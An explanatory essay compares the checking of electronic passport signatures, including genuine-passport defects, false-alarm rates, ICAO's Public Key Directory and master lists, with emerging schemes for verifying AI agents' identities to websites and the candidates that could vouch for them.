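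Sites cannot tighten their checks by turning away every unsigned visitor, because people browsing the web don't sign their requests and some agents look just like human visitors. Segura says sites still need *fingerprinting*, which recognises software by its technical characteristics. Google also advises sites to keep checking internet addresses by default and to treat its signatures as supplementary.

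Even a verified signature may not come from an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity. This matters for a service meant only for AI agents, but much less for a site that only needs to know which operator to complain to.

### Who gains from a signature

Websites have a clearer reason to check credentials than border agencies did. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Cloudflare has listed 14 problems that AI agents cause and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them. Cloudflare sells services to those websites, so it has an interest in the argument, but part of the problem is real. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that site operators can see the company between them and the user, but not the user.

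A site that can recognise only Meta cannot block one Muse user without blocking the rest, just as it cannot block one of a thousand copies that share a key. Cloudflare now offers a *Hashed User ID*, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, though Rijo says its members are unnamed.

Operators have mixed incentives. Signing protects them from impostors and may help their agents get past a site's defences, but it also makes the agents easier for a site to slow down, charge or block. In July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for verified bots and, on the same day, began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers. Sites can only do this if they know who operates the crawler.

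Some operators prefer not to be recognised. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of BrowserUse, which advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". *FP-Agent* calls voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. This is right if the aim is to catch every agent, but signatures can still be useful if sites use them to treat cooperative operators better than unknown visitors.

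An operator currently gains little by signing if most sites admit its agent anyway, and a site gains little by checking if few agents sign. *terms.txt* suggests a test of whether sites can change this by themselves. If they publish terms and issue receipts for a year and operators behave no differently, the incentive has to come from somewhere else.

Payment companies could push for the adoption of credentials, much as the United States pushed for passport chips by making them a condition of visa-free travel. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build their agent payment systems on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, and a card network can decline a payment that lacks the right credential. This would not affect most agent traffic because, according to Southern, most of the requests in the security firm's data went to product and search pages, not checkouts. A train company would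 still not know whose agent was searching its timetable, but it could find out before the agent spent Jane's £74.

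## When a genuine credential fails the check

A border agency that starts checking signatures will find that some genuine passports fail. The data may be badly encoded, a certificate may have expired, or the agency may not have the certificate it needs. The traveller has usually done nothing wrong, but an officer or an automated gate still has to decide what to do. Websites that check AI agents' credentials have the same problem, usually without a person on hand to resolve it.

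### Valid, invalid and unable to tell

In a draft standard for electronic signatures, the European standards body ETSI (2021) defines three possible results for a signature check. A signature passes if the cryptographic checks succeed and it meets the verifier's other requirements. It fails if the cryptographic checks fail, or if there is proof that the signer's certificate was invalid when the signer used it. If the verifier cannot establish either, the result is *indeterminate*.

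If Alice has lost Bob's public key, for example, she can't check the signature on his message, so the signature can't help her tell whether it is genuine or forged.

Border systems can fail to distinguish between a passport that fails a check and one that they could not fully check. At an ICAO event in 2025, Patrick Beer of the Swiss federal police gave the example of a correct passport whose country certificate was missing from the border system. ICAO warns that showing officers the same "failed" message for every kind of problem could send many travellers to secondary inspection.

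Whether a malformed signature should count as failed or indeterminate depends on the circumstances. ETSI counts a signature as failed if it is too badly formed for the software to process. This makes sense for a contract, because the recipient can ask the sender to sign it again. A traveller at a border desk can't ask the passport office to re-sign a passport, so it seems better to treat a malformed passport signature as indeterminate.

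### Why genuine passports fail

Rajeshkumar (2017) reported in *E-Passport Validation* that, of the 112 countries whose electronic passports he had data on, 55 had problems with the chip data or the signature file. An ICAO working group investigated many of the same faults, according to an article from about that time in Keesing Platform, a publication on identity documents. The table combines their counts.

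| Fault | Countries |
|---|---|
| The signature file gives the parts of an issuer's name in the wrong order | 14 |
| The country certificate has the wrong country code or none | 10 |
| The description of the signature algorithm lacks a required entry | 9 |
| The signer's certificate expires before some of the passports | 8 |
| The signer's certificate does not identify the country certificate above it | 5 |
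| The signature has an extra zero in front | 2 |

*Wrongly encoded data* can make a check fail even when the signature is mathematically correct. In Bob's toy scheme, every signature is a remainder after dividing by 33, so it has at most two digits. Suppose Bob writes his signature as 020 instead of 20. Alice's software accepts at most two digits, so it rejects the signature before doing the arithmetic, which would have given the right answer, 14.

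Some encoding faults come from the standards themselves. Nine countries left out an entry in the description of the signature algorithm, and Keesing Platform says the internet standard on this point was a bit confusing. Some border systems handled the omission, while others reported the passports as fraudulent. Another country used two different hash algorithms where it should have used the same one twice. This affected about 80% of its electronic passports, and most border systems could not verify them.

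*Missing certificate fields* break the chain between a passport and its country. The signer's certificate should identify the country certificate used to verify it. Without that field, the border system may be unable to connect the two, even if it holds the right country certificate.

A *signer's certificate that expires too early* often results from a passport office's renewal rules. Suppose a country issues five-year passports, uses each signing key for three months, and makes the key's certificate last five and a half years. That is long enough for an ordinary passport. But if the country adds the time left on an old passport to the new one, somebody who renews a year early gets a six-year passport, which can fail the check for its last six months or so.

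One country made a simpler mistake. It meant to limit the use of a private key to three months, but instead set the certificate to expire after three months. In another country, the law limited these certificates to three years, although passports were valid for five. Both countries had corrected the problem by the time of the article, but many of the affected passports were still in circulation.

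The *issuer may be unknown* to the verifier, as in Beer's example. A verifier can also cause this problem itself. In *What to do if certificates for passive authentication fail*, Kliashchou writes that if a business relies on a master list whose signing certificate has expired, passports that passed the day before start to fail, and the employee at the counter is unlikely to guess why. Kliashchou is the chief technology officer of Regula, which sells identity checks, but he says such errors have happened.

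Finally, the *chip may be unreadable*. ICAO advises the officer to first check whether the passport should have a chip, by looking for the chip symbol or finding out whether the issuing country still has passports without chips in circulation. If it should have one, the officer may want to look more closely for signs of tampering.

It is unclear how often chips stop working. Rajeshkumar considers the hardware very stable and finds most defects in the data. Magnasco, in *When digital identity fails*, gives more weight to wear and accidental damage. He gives no failure rate, and says few organisations systematically record the state of the chip when they detect fraud. He is the marketing director of a company that sells identity technology to governments.

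### How often genuine passports fail

The best-known figures come from Rajeshkumar's presentation to ICAO's 2022 symposium. He had identified 23 defects across 55 countries. Border agencies he had spoken to put false alarms at between 11% and 46% of all validations, depending on who was travelling and which software the agency used. (He calls them "false negatives", because a good passport gets a negative result.)

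*E-Passport Validation* (Rajeshkumar, 2019) gave exactly the same figures three years earlier. They come from conversations with agencies, not from a published study, so readers can't tell whether the agencies counted failures the same way. Rajeshkumar's work on Doc 9303 puts him in a good position to know, but he also runs a company and describes its work on handling these defects.

His figures on certificates are firmer because he could examine the certificates directly. In December 2021, 1,844 of the 16,053 document signer certificates in the collection (about 11%) had errors, and these came from 14 of 45 countries. Among country signing certificates, 17 of 395 (about 4%) had errors, and these came from 10 of 107 countries.

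The share of certificates that are faulty isn't the share of passports that will fail. One document signer may have signed a few hundred passports and another 100,000. An error in a country certificate can affect every passport below it, so 17 faulty country certificates could affect more passports than 1,844 faulty signer certificates. Some errors don't stop a passport from passing.

Newer figures come from Finland, which tested a *digital travel credential* in 2023 and 2024. This is a copy of the passport's chip data that travellers keep on their phones and send to the border authority before a trip. Hansson and Bonn (2024) report in *Finnish DTC Pilot* that a third of genuine chips have a defect. This is close to Rajeshkumar's 2017 estimate that about 34% of electronic passports presented at the border had defects, and the two figures may not be independent.

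A passport with a defect can still pass. Rajeshkumar (2025), in *Updates to Doc 9303*, reports that a one-month trial in Finland found 13 kinds of defect, which he groups by whether they will, can or won't make passive authentication fail. Bonn (2024), in *The Finnish DTC Type 1 pilot*, writes that genuine passports "regularly fail validation", but he doesn't say how many. The pilot was also small, with 466 registered users who made 355 border crossings with the credential, according to Lahtinen (2024), in *Finnish DTC Pilot*.

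There seems to be no newer estimate of the false-alarm rate than the range of 11% to 46%. The rate could be lower today, since states have corrected some defects and software has improved, but the Finnish evidence suggests that the problem persists.

### What a failed check says about fraud

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected frauds, because fraud is rare. Senator Ron Wyden's office reported 12 arrests from more than 3 million American checks, or about four per million. Suppose a border checks a million passports, four are fraudulent, and all four fail. The table shows what happens at different false-alarm rates.

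| False-alarm rate | Genuine passports that fail | Frauds among all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 460,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 11% | 110,000 | 1 in 27,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 250 |

The numbers come from different borders and are only an illustration. American officers probably didn't have a false-alarm rate of 11%, which would have meant about 330,000 failures among 3 million passports. Some frauds may also have gone undetected. But even if fraud were ten times as common, an 11% rate would still produce about 2,750 false alarms for each fraud.

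A failed check is still some evidence of fraud. At a false-alarm rate of 11%, a failure raises the chance that a passport is fraudulent from 4 in a million to about 36 in a million. This might justify a second look, but an officer who treated the traveller as a criminal would almost always be wrong.

The officer can learn much more from the reason for the failure. In his 2019 presentation, Rajeshkumar says that if the photograph on the chip doesn't match its hash, the officer should treat the passport as fraudulent. He doubts that a mismatch in data group 11, which holds optional personal details, is as serious. Hash mismatches still need to be interpreted with some care, since his 2017 list of defects includes them.

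Suppose software can trace 109,000 of the 110,000 false alarms to known defects and confirm that those passports are genuine. Officers then have about 1,000 failures to examine, including the four frauds. About one failure in 250 is now a fraud, instead of one in 27,500, although the number of frauds and defective passports hasn't changed. How well this works depends on how the software handles the known defects.

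### Three ways to handle known defects

#### Leave the decision to an officer

An officer can look at the booklet, question the traveller and use common sense. Automated gates usually rely on this as the fallback. According to Rajeshkumar, a single officer often watches four to six gates and decides whether to let through each traveller whose check fails.

Suppose an officer watches five gates, and each processes three travellers a minute. With a false-alarm rate of 11%, the officer handles a failure about every 36 seconds, and with a rate of 46%, about every nine seconds. Almost all of these travellers have genuine passports, so the officer gets used to letting them through. Rajeshkumar warns that this makes officers less sensitive to possible fraud and that tiredness leads to mistakes.

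Officers may also lack the knowledge to interpret the result. Beer says border guards are very good at detecting fraudulent documents, but their training still concentrates on the physical document. Inspection software can make the result harder to understand by showing every technical detail. Rajeshkumar recommends showing officers only what they need to decide the next step.

#### Tolerate listed defects

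A border agency can keep a list of known passport defects by issuing country. If a passport fails the check because of a defect listed for its country, the system accepts it. This is easy to set up and spares many honest travellers a delay.

But the system accepts these passports without establishing that the signature is good. In Bob's case, Alice might decide to accept any message in his name whose signature has one digit too many. She would then accept 020, which is his signature with an extra zero, but also 021, which isn't his signature. In the same way, a false passport that failed for the listed reason would look like a genuine one with the defect. A defect list can therefore be abused, and the check gives less protection as more people learn what is on the list.

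#### Repair the defect in software

The software can instead correct for the defect and then finish the check. Alice removes the extra zero and does the arithmetic as usual, so she accepts 020 and rejects 021. Rajeshkumar thinks this can bring false alarms close to zero, because it can handle most of the known defects.

Repairing defects takes more work than keeping a list. Somebody has to analyse each defect, write the correction and make sure that it doesn't weaken the check. The software also needs regular updates, because new defects keep appearing. Not all defects are suitable for repair. Rajeshkumar's team chose not to repair certificates that don't identify the country certificate above them, and it couldn't repair some early passports whose signature files were cut short. The Finnish pilot built this kind of repair into its verification software, which also recorded defects for later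 analysis and found some new ones.

Repair seems clearly better than a defect list where possible, because the system still checks the signature. It also leaves officers fewer passports to examine, so they can give each one more attention. But agencies that can't maintain their own software will depend on their suppliers, and Rajeshkumar says different programs can give different results for the same passport.

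None of these responses fixes the defective passports. An ICAO working group began discussing chip defects in 2015 and later had ICAO write to the states concerned. But a state that fixes its production today may still have defective passports in circulation for another ten years.

### Refusing or admitting when a check cannot finish

Engineers say a system *fails closed* if it refuses a request when it can't complete a check, and *fails open* if it admits the request anyway. European border rules mix the two. Under the European Union's *Schengen Borders Code* (2016), guards must check that the chip data on foreign visitors' passports is authentic, "subject to the availability of valid certificates", so a missing certificate doesn't by itself stop a guard from admitting someone.

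The rules are stricter for automated checks. Later European Union amendments allow foreign visitors to use self-service border checks only if the system can confirm the chip data with a complete and valid chain of certificates. If it can't, the gate stays closed and the traveller has to see a guard, which takes longer but doesn't necessarily end the trip.

Digital travel credentials show what happens when there is no person to look at and no booklet to examine. Lahtinen explains that any error in the passport's chip or certificates carries over to the digital copy. The Finnish pilot kept ordinary passport control as a fallback. Hansson and Bonn consider a traveller with a defective credential and no physical passport, at a border whose software can't handle the defect, and their answer is "No clearance".

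An AI agent is in this position unless the website provides another way to check. Suppose Rail Helper's agent signs an order for Jane's £74 ticket, but the train company can't fetch the agent's public key because Rail Helper's server is down. The result is indeterminate. The company could refuse the order, accept it, or ask Jane to sign in and confirm it.

The choice between refusing and accepting depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that such an order is fraudulent, *L* the company's loss if it accepts a fraudulent order, and *C* its loss if it refuses an honest one. Accepting costs *pL* on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the company does better to accept if:

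*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the company would lose £74 on a fraudulent order and £5 in profit by refusing an honest one, it should accept such orders if fewer than about 6% of them are fraudulent. For a bank that earns £5 on a £5,000 transfer, the limit is about 0.1%. For a timetable search, where one bad request does almost no harm, the company could admit the agent as an unknown visitor and limit how many searches it makes.

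The main weakness of this calculation is that *p* can change. If fraudsters learn that the train company accepts orders whenever a check can't finish, more of them will cause checks to fail that way. A company that measured *p* while refusing these orders could badly underestimate it. It could start by accepting only a few of these orders, or only small ones, and see whether *p* rises.

Asking Jane is often the better choice, because it replaces the missing evidence. Like sending a traveller to secondary inspection, it causes delays if it happens too often.

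An agent's operator can usually correct a fault much faster than a passport office can. If Rail Helper encodes its signatures wrongly, all its agents' requests may fail at once, but it could fix the software and sign correctly the same day. Websites therefore have less reason to repair faulty signatures than border agencies do. If websites silently accept faulty signatures, the operator may never notice the fault, and every new website will have to accept them too.

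A strict website should still tell the operator what went wrong. The errors "the signature has expired" and "we could not fetch your key" require different fixes, and an agent that learns only that its request failed may keep repeating it.

### Testing before launch

Many of the faults in genuine passports were avoidable. Keesing Platform advises passport offices to test new designs against Doc 9303, with help from an independent laboratory if necessary, and to build quality checks into production. Beer describes separate conformance tests for the data on the chip and for the certificates, both of which a state can run before it issues any passports.

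Passport readers need testing too. ICAO has adopted a new way of encoding the photograph on the chip, which readers had to support by the start of 2026 and passport offices must use by 2030. To see whether they were ready, states and suppliers brought sample passports and readers to Sydney in October 2024 and to Singapore in February 2025. Some of the tests used deliberate encoding errors. Rajeshkumar gives these results:

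| | Sydney | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Sample passports with correct encoding | 52% | 86% |
| Successful readings in tests without deliberate errors | 79% | 95% |
| Successful readings in tests with errors | 37% | 62% |

Participants did much better in Singapore, only four months later. Some of the improvement may be due to a change in who took part, and the Singapore test was small, with ten participants bringing passports and ten inspection systems. Still, nearly half the sample passports in Sydney were wrong, and it was much cheaper to find this out at a test than after issuing millions.

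The results for passports with errors are less encouraging than they look. Rajeshkumar's 62% for Singapore combines the 16% of tests that counted as full successes with the 46% in which the reader displayed the photograph without any warning. An officer using such a reader wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

Strict testing also conflicts with keeping false alarms low. The existing test specification for inspection systems requires them to fail a passport with an encoding error, so a border agency could buy a reader that conforms perfectly and find that it rejects genuine passports from dozens of countries. Rajeshkumar regards this as a serious problem, and ICAO could resolve it through its work on requirements for inspection systems.

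Developers of agent credentials could run similar tests more easily, because they don't need to make booklets or fly them to Singapore. Several operators could sign the same set of requests, including some with deliberate faults, and several websites could check them. The organisers would then count how often a website rejected a valid request, accepted a faulty one, or returned no clear result.

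No one appears to have published how often websites wrongly turn away honest operators' agents. The published tests of agent-identity software mostly concern attacks. Nguyen and Husain's simulation, for instance, measured the share of attacks that their prototype managed to contain. DataDome's test of popular websites measured how many let automated visitors in.

A useful test need not be very large. If a website accepts 3,000 valid requests without a false alarm, its developers can be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. This only works if the requests are a fair sample of what the website will receive. Almost identical requests from one agent would mostly test the same software, and would probably miss the kind of fault that made passports from particular countries fail. The test should include different operators, credential formats and network conditions,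 and should be repeated when any of the software changes.

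## Trust between countries without a common authority

Governments have to exchange passport certificates with no common authority over them, and some are hostile to one another. Hornek describes the system as a sovereign framework, managed by states, with "no single root". Each issuing state is the trust anchor for its own passports, and each border authority decides which states' certificates it accepts.

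A single root would make checking easier, because one body would sign every country's certificate and a border system would need only that body's key. But the holder of that key could also certify a false signing authority for any country, or cripple a country's passports by refusing to renew its certificate. The United States and Iran, which both take part in the PKD, would probably not agree on who should hold it. Doing without a root also limits the damage from a stolen key, because Utopia's key can sign only Utopian passports.

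### Exchanging certificates in pairs

The simplest way for two countries to share certificates is to send them to each other, which ICAO calls *bilateral exchange*. ICAO says they can use a diplomatic courier, email, a website or a server run by the issuing authority.

A certificate is not secret. According to ICAO, a state can publish it on its website without breaching the standard. But anybody can make a certificate that names Utopia, so the receiving state has to make sure that it came from Utopia's passport office.

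Two separate channels can solve this. Utopia emails the certificate and sends a printed copy of its hash by diplomatic post. The receiving authority hashes the emailed file and compares the result with the printed hash. Anyone who replaced the emailed certificate would also have to replace the printed hash to avoid detection.

Exchanging certificates directly is manageable for a few neighbours, but the work grows quickly as more parties join. Among 110 parties, there are 110 × 109 ÷ 2 = 5,995 pairs. Each pair exchanges in both directions, so the parties make 11,990 deliveries. With a shared directory, they make 110 uploads. A 111th party would have to arrange 110 new exchanges without a directory, or one upload with it.

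The directory saves deliveries, not decisions. After the 110 uploads, each border authority still has 109 other issuers to accept or refuse.

### How the Public Key Directory works

ICAO's Council created the PKD in 2007 at the request of member states. A country joins by accepting a memorandum of understanding on participation and cost sharing. Only one body in each country can sign it, so the passport office and the border agency have to agree on which of them will sign.

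A 15-member board manages the PKD's money, contracts and procedures. According to ICAO, the participants nominate the members and the ICAO Council appoints them. A private company runs the system under contract.

A new participant goes through these steps:

1. It lodges a notice of participation and pays a one-off registration fee of $15,900.
2. It connects its own system to the directory.
3. It deposits its country signing certificate with ICAO in a *key import ceremony*.
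4. It uploads its document signer certificates and revocation lists, which the PKD validates with the deposited certificate.
5. Other participants download them, automatically if they wish.

Everything the country uploads later depends on this ceremony. If ICAO accepted a false certificate then, whoever made it could upload false document signers in the country's name. ICAO therefore requires the certificate to arrive by secure diplomatic means, which can include the printed-hash method.

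When ICAO launched its own master list in 2020, its secretary general, Fang Liu, stressed that member states had "personally delivered" every certificate on it, according to Identity Week's *ICAO takes steps to strengthen global border management and security*. In 2025, however, a representative deposited the certificate in person in Montreal in only 13 of the 24 ceremonies ICAO completed.

The annual fee for 2026 is $18,421.85. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) divides it into two parts. ICAO's own budget for the PKD is $771,400, which it shares equally among 107 participants, so each pays $7,209.35. The rest goes to the companies that run the system. ICAO changed companies in the spring, so participants pay a quarter of the old company's annual charge and three quarters of the new one's:

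0.25 × $13,350 + 0.75 × $10,500 = $11,212.50

The total was $20,795 in 2025. It should keep falling, because the new company charges each participant less as more join. A participant has 15 months to become active, and after that it pays the company's share whether or not it uses the system.

Anyone can also download the PKD's contents for free, but only manually. A small border agency could start this way, but someone would have to keep downloading the latest files. ICAO warns that this staff time makes the free option more expensive than it looks.

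The new company's system replaced the old one on 27 March 2026. ICAO says the new system can also carry the keys for checking digital visas, health certificates and electronic identity cards.

Companies have had limited access since 2021 through a pilot project. Fifty of them can use PKD data to check documents for travel. An airline, for example, could check a passport through a passenger's phone before the passenger reaches the airport. ICAO planned to replace the pilot with a paid programme in September 2026 but now expects to launch it in 2027.

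Until 2021, ICAO kept certificates that broke the technical standard in a separate part of its Public Key Directory (PKD). It then stopped separating them, on the grounds that approving certificates was not the PKD's job. ICAO still tells participants about faults, but a border agency that downloads a certificate has to deal with any faults that remain.

### Master lists

The PKD distributes document signer certificates individually, but it distributes country signing certificates only in *master lists*. A country makes a master list by collecting other countries' certificates, checking that they are authentic, and signing the whole collection. According to ICAO, another country that trusts the publisher can then download the list instead of exchanging certificates separately with every issuer on it.

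ICAO's own Master List contained 536 certificates from 95 issuers at the end of 2025. That is an average of more than five per issuer, because states replace their signing keys every few years and border agencies still need the old certificates to check older passports. By 15 July 2026 the list had grown to 579.

ICAO signs the list with a key that the United Nations has certified through the signing authority for UN travel documents. The United Nations certificate is on the list too, but that copy isn't enough to show that the list is real, because somebody could make a false list, include a false United Nations certificate, and sign the list with the matching key. ICAO therefore offers to give states the real certificate separately. It also tells every user of the list to set their own policy for trusting its contents.

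Some border agencies may do little more than install the list. For them, the United Nations is in effect a world root, though nobody gave it that role.

An agency can reduce this dependence by comparing lists. Suppose Arcadia, another imaginary country, finds the same Utopian certificate on ICAO's list and on two national ones. This is good evidence if all three publishers got the certificate from Utopia, but only one piece of evidence if two of them copied it from the third. Arcadia cannot tell which happened from the lists alone, because they do not record how their publishers obtained each certificate.

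Lists can also be out of date. PKD participants have no duty to publish a master list, to include any particular certificate or to add new ones by a deadline. ICAO updates its own list about every three months. If Utopia starts using a new signing certificate just after an update, a border agency that relies only on ICAO's list may be unable to verify new Utopian passports for most of the next three months.

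Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao each issue passports, and all three use the country code CN in their certificates. A border system also has to check the organisation's name to tell the three issuers apart.

### Nigeria's missing certificates

Nigeria joined the PKD on 13 April 2009, before Switzerland or the Netherlands, according to ICAO. In September 2024 its interior minister and its head of immigration went to Montreal for a key import ceremony, which allAfrica reported as the country's enrolment in the PKD. A year later the minister listed full PKD integration among the milestones of his passport reforms, according to PRNigeria (2025). In January 2026 ICAO's Council approved Nigeria for a seat on the PKD Board.

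Some Nigerian passports were still failing passive authentication at foreign borders. To fix this, Nigerian officials held another ceremony in Montreal on 13 July 2026 and imported all of the country's existing signing certificates (Nigeria Immigration Service, *Nigeria Strengthens Global Passport Authentication*, 15 July 2026).

The service did not say how many passports had failed, at which borders, or what the 2024 ceremony had left out. The most likely explanation is that Nigeria had deposited only some of its certificates. It had more than one version of its passport in circulation before it moved to a single series, so it may also have had several signing certificates. A partial deposit would explain why only some holders had trouble. The problem may also have been limited to certain borders because other countries had obtained the missing certificates directly.

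Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* describes the July ceremony as the end of a process that began in 2024. ICAO issued a new version of its Master List on 15 July, but each border agency still has to download it, decide to accept the new certificates and install them at its desks and gates. Nigeria's immigration service is therefore probably too optimistic when it says that border systems in every PKD member state can now verify Nigerian passports seamlessly.

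Membership of the PKD was therefore a poor guide to whether a Nigerian traveller's passport would pass. A passport office could get a better idea by asking a few foreign border agencies to read sample passports from every series and year still in use. An operator of AI agents has a similar problem if it registers its key in one directory and assumes that every website will find it. If some websites do not, the operator's customers may discover the failure before the operator does.

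### Authenticating an issuer and recognising it

Before a border officer admits a Utopian traveller, the officer's government has to check whether a certificate belongs to Utopia's passport office. This is *authentication* of the issuer, and a courier or a master list can help with it. The government also has to decide whether to accept passports from that office. This is *recognition*, a political and legal decision.

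A government can verify who issued a passport and still refuse to accept it. In December 2022 the European Union decided not to accept Russian passports issued in occupied parts of Ukraine or in Georgia's breakaway regions. The signature on such a passport may be valid, but European governments object to where Russia issued it and to whom, so a better signature would not make them accept it.

Governments can also accept a passport without recognising the issuer as a state. Many countries admit travellers on Taiwanese passports but have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. They need a reliable document identifying the traveller, and they can get one without settling Taiwan's status.

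A country can accept another country's passports without fully trusting them. If Arcadia thinks that Utopia's passport office is careless about checking applicants' identities, it would probably still accept Utopian passports but require visas, so that its own officials can look into each traveler before the trip. Refusing the passports altogether would shut out every honest Utopian too.

Websites have the same options with agents' credentials. A train company might verify that a credential came from a certain issuer and still ignore it, because that issuer gives credentials to anyone who pays. Or it might accept the issuer's credentials for timetable searches but not for purchases. Neither choice requires a change to the credential's format, so a common format will not by itself make issuers acceptable to everyone.

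### When the reader needs permission

In passive authentication, the passport has to convince the reader. Some states also want the reader to convince the passport before it releases fingerprints, which are more sensitive than a photograph of a face that anyone can see. The European Union uses a method called *Extended Access Control* for this. It includes chip authentication, described earlier, and a further check called *terminal authentication*, which works as follows:

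1. Utopia sets up a second authority, separate from the one that signs passports, and stores its public key on every chip.
2. Arcadia asks Utopia for permission to read fingerprints. If Utopia agrees, it certifies the office that manages Arcadia's passport readers.
3. That office gives each reader its own certificate, which typically lasts between a day and a month.
4. At the border, the reader sends these certificates to the chip, which checks that they lead back to the stored Utopian key.
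5. The chip sends the reader a random challenge, and the reader signs it. If the signature is correct, the chip releases the data that the certificates cover.

The chip is now the verifier, but it has no clock, so it estimates the date from the certificates it has already received. A rarely used passport may therefore accept a reader's expired certificate.

This arrangement requires more of the two countries than exchanging signing certificates does. Utopia has to trust Arcadia to guard its readers and handle the fingerprints properly, because the chip has no control over the data after releasing them. Arcadia has to keep its permission current with every country whose passport fingerprints it wants to read. The PKD can't help, because its memorandum does not cover these certificates.

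For all 110 participants to read the fingerprints in one another's passports, they would need 11,990 separate permissions. The certificates for the offices that manage readers last three months at most, so the participants would have to renew them nearly 48,000 times a year. Checking a face is much simpler, because Arcadia can read the signature and photograph in a Utopian passport without Utopia's permission.

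An agent that carries personal details needs some protection of this kind. In Flanagan's example, an agent looks for a flight that suits its user's medical condition. A website's certificate identifies the site but doesn't establish whether the site has a good reason to ask about the condition. Most of the agent schemes focus on authenticating the agent to the website. Extended Access Control would be far too cumbersome for ordinary shopping, but the user could at least decide in advance which kinds of business may receive which details.

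### How the web chooses its authorities

Websites also use certificates, and the web has no single root either. But the people who rely on the certificates don't usually choose the trust anchors. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each keep a list of the certificate authorities their software accepts, and most people who use a browser have never seen its list. To be listed, an authority has to pass audits and follow the list's rules.

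A web authority also has much wider scope than a passport authority. Utopia's signing key is good only for Utopian passports, whereas most authorities on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any website in the world. Suppose there are 100 such web authorities, and each of them, like Utopia's passport authority, has an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of its key in a given year. The chance that somebody could forge a Utopian passport's signature is then 0.1%, but the chance for a particular website's certificate is about 9.5%, because any of the 100 keys would do.

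To limit this risk, browser makers have pushed authorities to enter new certificates in public logs. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Browser makers can also be much stricter than border agencies. In 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, after Entrust repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Entrust's customers could get certificates from another company, but a Nigerian whose passport fails a check can't go to another country's passport office. Border agencies therefore have to tolerate faults that would lead browser makers to reject a web authority.

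Browser makers choose which certificates their browsers trust, and this sometimes gives them power over governments. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told people to install a certificate that would have let it read their encrypted web traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate in their browsers. This protected the privacy of people in Kazakhstan, but it also meant that three American organisations had overruled a state on its own territory. Most governments would not accept a passport system run this way.

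Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing agents' requests, uses the web's existing trust arrangement, because sites rely on ordinary web certificates when they fetch operators' keys.

### Who could vouch for AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which agents deal with one another. A single organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may follow agreed rules, or the agents may work on public infrastructure with no central authority.

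Passports fit the middle setting, since states have agreed on a standard and a memorandum. Agents on the open web are mostly in the third setting. They can't fall back on exchange in pairs, as two governments can, because 10,000 operators dealing with a million websites would make 10 billion pairs. Nearly every website will have to rely on someone else to vouch for most operators, and there are several candidates.

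#### States

A state can use its civil and company registers, courts and police to find the person or company behind an agent and make them pay for damage the agent causes. No private issuer can do this to the same extent. A public credential could also be open to operators that a commercial gatekeeper would turn away.

The main objection to a similar credential for AI agents is that it is unclear which state should issue it. A traveller's nationality determines which state issues the passport, but an agent's operator, servers and user may be in three different countries. If any state could issue the credential, operators might choose the state with the weakest rules, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax requirements. A government could also deny credentials to services it dislikes.

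#### European identity wallets

The European Union has told its members to offer *digital identity wallets*, phone apps that hold official credentials, by the end of 2026. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see these wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents.

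The wallets are a good candidate for that role when the task is to identify the principal. Each member state has to accept the others' wallets, so a shop in Spain could rely on a credential from Finland. Users can choose which details in a credential to reveal. Services that want to use the wallets must register and state what data they intend to request, which gives users some of the protection that Extended Access Control gives the fingerprints stored in a passport.

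If Jane lives in Britain, however, she probably won't have a wallet when she sends an agent to buy her ticket to Leeds. A wallet also identifies Jane, not her agent, so someone still has to connect the two. And if wallets make it easy to ask for a name, shops may start asking for one when proof of payment would do.

#### The company identifier system

GLEIF's system of company identifiers already works across borders and has public oversight, and its approved issuers check each company against official records. GLEIF has less at stake in any particular agent's success than most of the other candidates, because it doesn't make AI models or sell bot protection. It is probably the strongest candidate for payments between companies.

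A company identifier can't identify Jane, though, and most small businesses don't have one. The issuers earn their fees from the companies they check, so someone has to make sure they don't compete by checking less carefully. Even a careful check shows only that a company exists. A newly registered company with no assets can have a valid identifier and still be unable to pay for what its agent does.

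#### AI developers

A developer that hosts its own model knows which version is running and can cut off a customer within minutes. A few companies' agents send much of the traffic, so signatures from a handful of developers could cover a large share of it.

But a developer has a conflict of interest when it vouches for agents built on its own models. It would lose revenue if it withdrew a big customer's credential, and it might get bad publicity if it admitted that one of its agents had misbehaved. It can give useful evidence about facts it controls, such as the model version, but a website should be wary of its opinion on whether an agent is safe. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't vouch for the copies at all because they don't know who is running them.

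#### Web infrastructure companies

Companies such as Cloudflare can notice an agent that misbehaves on one site, warn other sites, and change a rule across their networks in hours. They already check signatures, so a small website could benefit without doing any work.

The objection is that Cloudflare acts as a gatekeeper, since it decides which agents count as verified and sells protection from the others. An operator it refuses, perhaps by mistake, could have trouble accessing a large part of the web at once. Browser makers have comparable power over certificate authorities, but they publish detailed rules and often discuss disputed cases in public. An infrastructure company that vouches for agents should do at least as much, and give operators a way to appeal.

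#### Card networks

Unlike most of the others, Visa and Mastercard have a working system for deciding who bears a loss. Banks check the customers, merchants sign contracts, and the network has rules for disputed payments. If an agent spends money without permission, these rules are at least a starting point for recovering the money.

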